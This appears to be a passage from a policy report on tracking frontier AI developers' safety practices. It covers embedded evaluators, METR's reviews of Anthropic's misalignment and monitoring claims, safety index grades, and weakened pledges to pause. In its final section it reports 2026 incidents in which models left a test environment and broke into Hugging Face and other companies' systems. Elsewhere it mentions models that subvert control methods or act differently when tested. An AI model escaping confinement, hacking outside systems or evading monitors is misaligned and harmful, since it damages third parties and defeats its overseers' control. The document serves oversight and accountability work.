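Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a short summary and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They concede that this won't remove the risk of embarrassment, because a regulator may also object to what it reads. A developer that can't answer everything should start with four questions:

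- Which worrying behaviors does it monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training software does a human expert review, and how?

The answer to the last question would be especially useful for tracking recursive self-improvement. A falling share would mean that AI systems were changing the process that builds their successors with less human checking. Figures for spending on coding agents can't show this.

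The proposal calls for a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. System cards are a poor substitute because they appear only with a release, and a company may use a model for research for months without releasing anything.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that verification is the weak point. A developer could understate its models' abilities if nobody else can test them. They argue that companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record would count against them if the truth came out. But if a model never leaves the company, the truth may not come out unless an employee discloses it or an outsider gains access to the model.

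### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to examine most models in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, describes three problems with this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). First, a model can do harm during internal use, long before the final test. Second, the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. Third, a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Apollo Research argues that final tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

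An embedded evaluator has continuing access to a company's staff, systems and unreleased models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared the role to that of the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He wanted the evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed unilaterally to having embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 that his company would do the same.

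| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace | On site, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
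| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to see the material and share their conclusions. They should be experts in testing frontier models and own no shares in the company. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

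Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized that Anthropic can't block METR's reports, which is an improvement on earlier terms that allowed it to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported the view of Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that access is not enough without evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat.

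Anthropic has already used the right to redact. It heavily redacted METR's November study of research at the company, saying that the confidential information could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But readers have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

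OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot covering the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The pilot's rules include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a procedure for settling disputes.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them or their successors. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages such behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

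Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a narrower task. In a six-week pilot, its staff will review the tests OpenAI uses after training to look for deception, manipulation and cheating (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The review could show whether OpenAI's reassuring results can be trusted. The pilot is too short to follow a frontier model from early training to release.

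NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He also thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's promise, because it presented the pilot as fulfilling a weaker pledge that companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The criticism is fair, because an assessor with a fixed scope can miss problems outside it.

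It is not clear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI has anything similar. Google and Meta have let outsiders examine internal models at least once, during METR's month-long study in early 2026. SpaceXAI did not take part, so trackers can say least about how it uses its models internally.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what outsiders can learn from greater access. In the August report, Anthropic made eight claims to support its view that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It argued that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that the misbehavior it knew about would do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely. It relied on safeguards to stop much of the remaining danger.

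Some of these safeguards search records of the models' activity for signs of trouble, but they may find them too late. Others block actions in advance, for example by confining a model to a sealed environment or requiring a review before its code goes into use, but these work only if they cover every route a model could take. Anthropic claimed only that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, hidden misalignment in all situations. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

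Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, without the access that METR's embedded staff later received. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

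Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

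Reassurance based on models' limited capability stops applying as models improve. The review appeared 97 days after the date the risk report covers, and according to METR's trend, time horizons grow by about 85% in that time. The agreement doesn't extend to the models that worried Mills's sources in November.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report about the danger of AI automating research. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR wrote that it would probably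 have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

METR saw a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data when it reviewed the same question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low, but if the models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic had missed the warning.

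## Grading the companies' safety practices

METR could examine Anthropic's arguments closely because the company gave it unpublished material. Anyone comparing all the developers has to rely mostly on public documents. The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts gives AI companies letter grades for safety. In the latest edition, published in July 2026, Anthropic came first with a C+.

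### How the index works

The institute's staff chose 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains. Each indicator covers one practice, such as rewarding outsiders for finding safety faults in a company's models. The staff selected nine companies: the five frontier developers, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral. They collected system cards, policies, research papers, benchmark scores and news reports on each company.

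The staff also sent the companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. The evidence stops at June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect that summer's break-ins by AI agents or the embedded evaluators who arrived in the autumn.

Seven reviewers read the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth-led campaign group Encode. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute supplied a grading scale based on absolute standards, but reviewers decided for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute then converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and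 averaged them twice:

domain score = average of the reviewers' grades in that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

The domains count equally toward the overall score, although they have different numbers of indicators. Existential safety has four and information sharing has ten, so an average existential safety indicator affects the overall score 2.5 times as much as an average information sharing indicator.

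### Results in 2026

The table shows the grades of the five frontier developers. The index lists SpaceXAI under its old name, xAI.

| Domain and number of indicators | Main topics | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms (9) | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | C | C | D- | F |
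| Safety frameworks (4) | Thresholds, safeguards, who decides | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety (4) | Plans and research for controlling future AI | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing (10) | Openness, voluntary pledges, policy positions | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall score** | | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** | **1.32** | **0.65** |

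Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33, so SpaceXAI ranked seventh of the nine companies. Anthropic led every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI led because it tested for a broader range of dangers and used a variety of outside testers. OpenAI's lead there was too small to show in the letter grades.

The companies scored lowest on existential safety. The report's text gives the highest grade in this domain as C-, but its table gives it as D+. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies. Those three did better than the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention".

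The evidence also revealed gaps that most of the companies share. None had tested the flagship model that the panel graded in a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Almost none had independent experts review their safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time, so the testing could not have prevented an accident during that period.

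### Changes between editions

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in 2024, covered six companies and placed Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported the reversal the following July. The table compares the scores in the July 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025) with those in the December 2025 edition and the latest one.

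| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| SpaceXAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

OpenAI passed Google DeepMind partly by publishing its whistleblowing policy. Google's score then rose by 0.32 in five months. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. Publishing such a policy is a disclosure, but it can also change conduct, because employees are more likely to report a danger if they know the rules that protect them.

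The three leaders' scores barely moved between the last two editions. OpenAI's grade in the index fell from a C+ to a C, because its score dropped by only 0.03 but crossed the boundary between the two grades at 2.3.

Some domain grades changed more, and stricter marking may explain part of this. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, six got a lower grade for risk assessment, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both went from B to C+. Six companies probably did not all become more careless at once. Reviewers may have expected more thorough tests for more capable models, and Trager was new to the panel. DeepSeek's overall score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year, which also looks more like a change in marking than in conduct.

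The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use. Meta's grade in that domain fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer pointed to a jury's $375 million verdict against the company over children's safety. The new indicators may have drawn attention to problems that counted for less in earlier editions.

Meta's overall score nevertheless rose, partly because the company changed its conduct by testing its models more and publishing a more detailed safety framework. It also answered the survey, which it had not done for the previous edition, and answering is itself one of the indicators.

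For the first time, SpaceXAI did not answer the survey. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, this could by itself account for at most 0.07 points of the company's 0.52-point fall. But the missing answers also left reviewers with less evidence. Sixteen of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing, as do three of the four governance indicators, and SpaceXAI's governance grade fell from D to F. Reviewers also criticized its conduct, including "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous capabilities.

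A higher grade doesn't always mean stronger commitments. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, even though the company had weakened its promise to pause development and one reviewer thought this had damaged safety frameworks throughout the industry. The framework was also the most detailed of the nine companies' and provided for outside reviews, so the panel may have credited these features while disapproving of the weaker promise.

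### How firm the ranking is

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is 0.27 points, slightly less than the step from a C to a C+. To judge whether the gap is meaningful, we would need to know how much the reviewers disagreed. Outsiders can't calculate this because the Future of Life Institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential.

The grades below are invented. For simplicity, each of seven reviewers gives each company one overall grade, and the resulting gap is the same as in the real index.

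| Invented reviewer | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C+ (2.3) | B- (2.7) | −0.4 |
| 2 | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | 0 |
| 3 | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | +0.3 |
| 4 | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | 0 |
| 5 | C- (1.7) | C (2.0) | −0.3 |
| 6 | C (2.0) | C- (1.7) | +0.3 |
| 7 | B (3.0) | D (1.0) | +2.0 |
| **Average** | **2.27** | **2.00** | **+0.27** |

Reviewer 7's grades account for the whole gap, and without them Google DeepMind would be ahead by 2.17 to 2.15. With the full panel, the gap is smaller than its standard error of 0.31 points, a measure of how much it would vary from one panel to another.

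But a panel that agreed could produce almost the same gap. If six reviewers placed OpenAI one step (0.3 points) higher and the seventh saw no difference, its lead would be 0.26, and it would stay at 0.25 or more if any one reviewer were left out. Readers can't use the published averages to distinguish these two cases.

Some public evidence favors the second case. In 2026 OpenAI's letter grade was higher than Google DeepMind's in three domains and equal in the other three, so no reweighting of those letters would put Google DeepMind ahead. OpenAI has also led Google DeepMind in three editions in a row, by 0.34, 0.23 and 0.27 points. But the panels overlap heavily, so these aren't three independent results. They show that this group of experts tends to rate OpenAI higher, and a different group might not.

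Larger gaps between companies' scores are less likely to depend on a single reviewer. If six of seven reviewers saw no difference between two companies, the seventh could create a gap of at most 4.3 / 7, or 0.61 points. With only four reviewers in each domain, the limit would be 1.08 points. Google DeepMind leads SpaceXAI by 1.36 points, so its lead almost certainly doesn't depend on one person.

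### Ratings that use other methods

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specializes in risk management, grades only the companies' safety frameworks, not their system cards or research papers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a vague one ("we may consider").

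The criteria have fixed weights, and SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations. A reader who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate the total, which isn't possible with the AI Safety Index. The scores still depend on judgment. SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and SpaceXAI 16%. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute therefore rank the same companies first, second and last among the five frontier developers, and both find that even the best company does poorly. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score only 51%.

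SaferAI rated Google DeepMind and Meta almost equally, while the 2026 index put Google 0.69 points ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes in more detail how a disaster could happen and how the company would monitor released models, whereas Google's relies more on wording that leaves the company free to choose. The index also gives credit for research and testing, where Google is stronger. The scores may also differ because companies have changed their frameworks since SaferAI read them. For example, SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 version, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

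The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the index's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence it supplied. The institute's reviewers did only the grading themselves.

A third rating, from the website AI Lab Watch, also places Google DeepMind above Meta, as the index does, with overall scores of 20% and 5% as cited by Stelling and colleagues. The site's scores on separate topics show why OpenAI and Google are hard to rank. Stein-Perlman (2025), who ran the site, gave Google 26% and OpenAI 0% for planning for dangerous capabilities, but gave Google 13% and OpenAI 32% for sharing information about risks. The ranking of the two therefore depends partly on how much weight the rater gives to planning and to openness.

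### Do the grades measure safety or disclosure?

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or keeps good ones secret. It also can't verify companies' statements, and assumes official reports are true. It doesn't grade spending on protecting models from theft because companies rarely disclose it, so a company with excellent security gets no credit for it.

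SaferAI's method has the same weakness to a greater degree, because it grades only written promises. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) includes earlier scores on criteria like SaferAI's. SpaceXAI got 57% for stating how much risk it would accept, compared with 7% for Anthropic and 3% for Google DeepMind. A year later, the index's reviewers called SpaceXAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", because nothing in its framework connected them to decisions about releasing a model.

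Removing the information-sharing domain from the 2026 index is one way to test the effect of disclosure. The companies stay in the same order, with scores on the remaining five domains of roughly 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.2 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.3 for Meta and 0.6 for SpaceXAI. The test is only partial, because reviewers also relied on companies' disclosures in those five domains.

Rewarding disclosure is also reasonable, because outsiders have no reason to assume that a silent company is careful, and a company with good practices can usually describe them without helping criminals or competitors. But a customer or regulator can't use a grade for disclosure to predict how a particular model will behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise tells business readers that the index's grades are not certifications and that buyers should ask for test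 results.

### Can a campaigning institute grade fairly?

Kulp reports that Tegmark, whose institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, wants companies to have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it, as drug makers must with drugs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers, including Russell, share the institute's worries about advanced AI.

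The institute's views are clearest in its indicators, one of which is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. The institute recruited signatories for that statement. A company could have sound reasons not to sign, and its refusal is little evidence of how well it tests its models.

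This indicator can't have much effect on the ranking, because with equal weights it would count for a sixtieth of the overall score, or 0.07 points at most. The institute's views are more likely to lower everyone's grades than to favor one company. SpaceXAI received an F despite Elon Musk's early donations to the institute. Reviewers who worried less about losing control of AI might give higher grades for existential safety, but they would read the same evidence, most of which the institute publishes.

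Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safeguards. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But Mistral also hadn't published the safety framework it promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and releasing open models doesn't prevent a company from writing one. Tegmark and the index's lead researcher both caution in Krishan (2026), *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, against concluding that closed models explain the high grades. SpaceXAI has closed models but scored close to DeepSeek, which releases open ones.

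The index's stated purpose is to put reputational pressure on companies. Tegmark told Axios that it is already influencing discussions inside them, but the public evidence is mixed. Five companies answered the survey in each of the last two editions, though Meta joined and SpaceXAI dropped out between them. According to The American Bazaar, xAI responded "Legacy media lies" to the December 2025 grades, in what seemed to be an automatic reply.

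### How a poor leader can look good

News reports tend to mention which company came first, which can make it seem safe. Krishan begins with this problem, noting that Anthropic, the company at the top of the index, was also facing questions about whether the US military had used its AI in a strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said he didn't know how the military had used the system.

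The institute tries to prevent this misreading by grading against absolute standards, so the best company gets a C+ instead of an automatic A. Averaging partly undermines this, because a good grade in one domain can make up for a bad one in another. A company with an A+ in five domains and an F in existential safety would score 3.58, a B+, despite having no credible plan to control the systems it hopes to build.

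Grading each company by its weakest domain would avoid this. Anthropic and OpenAI would then tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and Meta and SpaceXAI would fail. This rule is harsh, and it makes each grade depend on a few reviewers' opinions about a single domain. But it is more appropriate if one serious failure could cause a catastrophe, because a company's openness about its models would not help it contain a model that had escaped its control.

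## Checking promises and incident reports against conduct

The graders rely heavily on what companies have promised in writing. Checking whether companies keep those promises takes longer, because they often change the wording and much of their conduct isn't public. The most important promise is to stop developing or releasing a model that has become too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each made a version of it, and all three now make at least part of it depend on what competitors do. Incident reports are another check on conduct. In 2026, models from four companies got into real outside systems during tests.

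### Turning a promise into a check

A tracker needs the exact text that was in force on a given date. Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. It keeps old versions on a public web page (Anthropic, 2026), but companies can change pages without notice. Software can detect such changes, but a person still has to judge whether they matter. In August, for example, ConductAtlas (2026), a small site that saves and compares company policies, flagged a change to OpenAI's governance framework page that was only a new link to a featured article.

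Comparing the full texts is safer than trusting a company's own list of changes. Anthropic's changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation elsewhere, so someone who read only the changelog would not learn that the new version dropped the pledge to pause. Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the changelog in OpenAI's 2025 framework was incomplete.

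The next step is to work out what evidence would show that the company had kept each promise, and who could see it.

| Promise | Evidence that the company kept it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect | Dated copies of the web page | Anyone |
| Anthropic will share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees | Confirmation from staff | Employees |
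| OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picks up worrying activity | Internal logs | Staff, or evaluators with access |
| OpenAI will halt development at its "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards | Records of training runs, and the date of the safeguards standard | Staff, or evaluators with access |

The tracker then compares the promise with events. A promise may be kept, kept late, broken, withdrawn before anything tested it, or impossible to check. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several of its own lapses. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and its new policy extended the deadline to six months. The three-day delay was a trivial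 breach. The longer deadline matters more, but it would not appear in a list of breaches.

Before declaring a breach, a tracker should ask the company for its account, because the company may read the promise differently. Google and its critics, for instance, disagreed over when the safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was due. The company may also supply a missing date or document, and its answer becomes part of the record.

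### What the companies promised in Seoul

The baseline for these promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more companies have joined since. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments make no exception for competition, but they are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

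METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, so it isn't a neutral judge of their value, but its comparison quotes the relevant passages.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 | Frontier developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | None |
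| Protection of models from theft | 11 | None |
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | None |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | SpaceXAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 | SpaceXAI |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | SpaceXAI |

METR records whether a framework has a clause on halting development, not how strong the clause is. METR's entry for Anthropic describes version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic replaced two months later.

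### How the pledges to pause changed

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the company said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. By then it had dropped a smaller promise, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

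Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released on February 24, removed the pledge to pause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, contains narrower promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
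- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay if necessary.

Neither promise applies if a close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell whether one is. Anthropic then promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. This is probably the most common situation, since companies know little about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to decide.

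Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The second test requires, among other things, that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR estimated in October that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, which is right at that threshold, so the promises may soon apply.

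OpenAI changed its framework earlier, in April 2025. The original version ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, according to Fortune (2025), the company could release a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements in response to a rival's less protected model only if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the company's leaders reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisers, with a board committee overseeing those decisions.

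Under Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company would pause further development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready. The February 2025 version added that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. METR still counted version 3.0 among the frameworks with conditions for halting both release and development. A tracker who only counted clauses would therefore miss that Google's promise had become conditional.

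Competitors can also affect a threshold less directly. Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, bases thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already provides the same help, a new model may not count as a unique cause. OpenAI avoids this problem for biological weapons by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline. With a fixed baseline, a company can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to another recent one.

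### The companies' reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. One executive, quoted by Semafor, said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Google DeepMind gave a related reason in its framework, that some safeguards do society much less good unless they are widely adopted. Semafor also reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

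OpenAI's clause concerns marginal risk, the extra danger that a model adds to what is already available. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, a second source may add little. But small additions from several companies could together be large. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI has more recently argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground.

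Critics answer that a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it even when stopping hurts the company. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". One reviewer, Stuart Russell, said the companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

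Russell's description goes further than the frameworks do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, whose first reaction was "rather negative," points out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, which outsiders can check more easily than a promise about a future emergency. It changed the policy openly and wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A tracker should therefore record the pledge as withdrawn before it was tested, unless there is evidence that Anthropic had already reached the point where it would have had to pause.

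The critics are right about the practical effect, though. Conditional promises can help companies cooperate if each can see what the others are doing, but Anthropic's conditions require strong evidence about competitors, which hardly anyone now has. If every company waits for proof that the others are careful, none has to stop.

### OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's promise to halt development was tested in August 2026. Under its 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, had objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

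On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the critical cyber threshold. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Some Astra training met the new security requirements, but many other workloads remained paused. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold and described stronger safeguards for releasing it.

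OpenAI clearly slowed down without waiting for its competitors. It is harder to establish whether it kept its exact promise. The duty to halt applies when a model reaches the threshold, and OpenAI could argue that this happened only on September 1, when it had new safeguards in place. A stricter reader would date the duty from August 7. To settle this, a tracker would have to ask OpenAI when it adopted a Critical standard and which Astra training runs took place before then. The August announcement didn't give dates for the two-week pause.

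OpenAI was also rewriting the framework during the same weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18. The old version may well have been inadequate, since it required no misuse safeguards during the kind of internal testing that went wrong in July. A tracker still needs a saved copy of it, because the rules in force in August are the ones that apply to Astra.

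### Break-ins during tests in 2026

The best-documented incident involved Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI's models broke into the company's servers on July 11 and were shut out two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models had done it during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had noticed the activity, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the damage when the two companies made contact.

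Other cases followed. Anthropic described four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta and Google confirmed cases covered in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

| Developer | What its models did | How the public learned of it |
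|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face and got into four accounts on other services | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI identified its models on July 21 |
| OpenAI | In a separate case, left a closed test environment and posted to the website GitHub | OpenAI disclosed it on July 20 |
| Anthropic | Broke into real outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic disclosed them between July 30 and September 9 |
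| Meta | Broke into another company's systems | Meta confirmed it in August |
| Google | Broke into three companies' systems | Google confirmed it in September |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused the model involved in the GitHub case. SpaceXAI is absent from the table, but it also took no part in METR's study of internal AI agents in early 2026, so its absence is not evidence that its models behaved better. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents in that study, so the cases in the news are a small selection.

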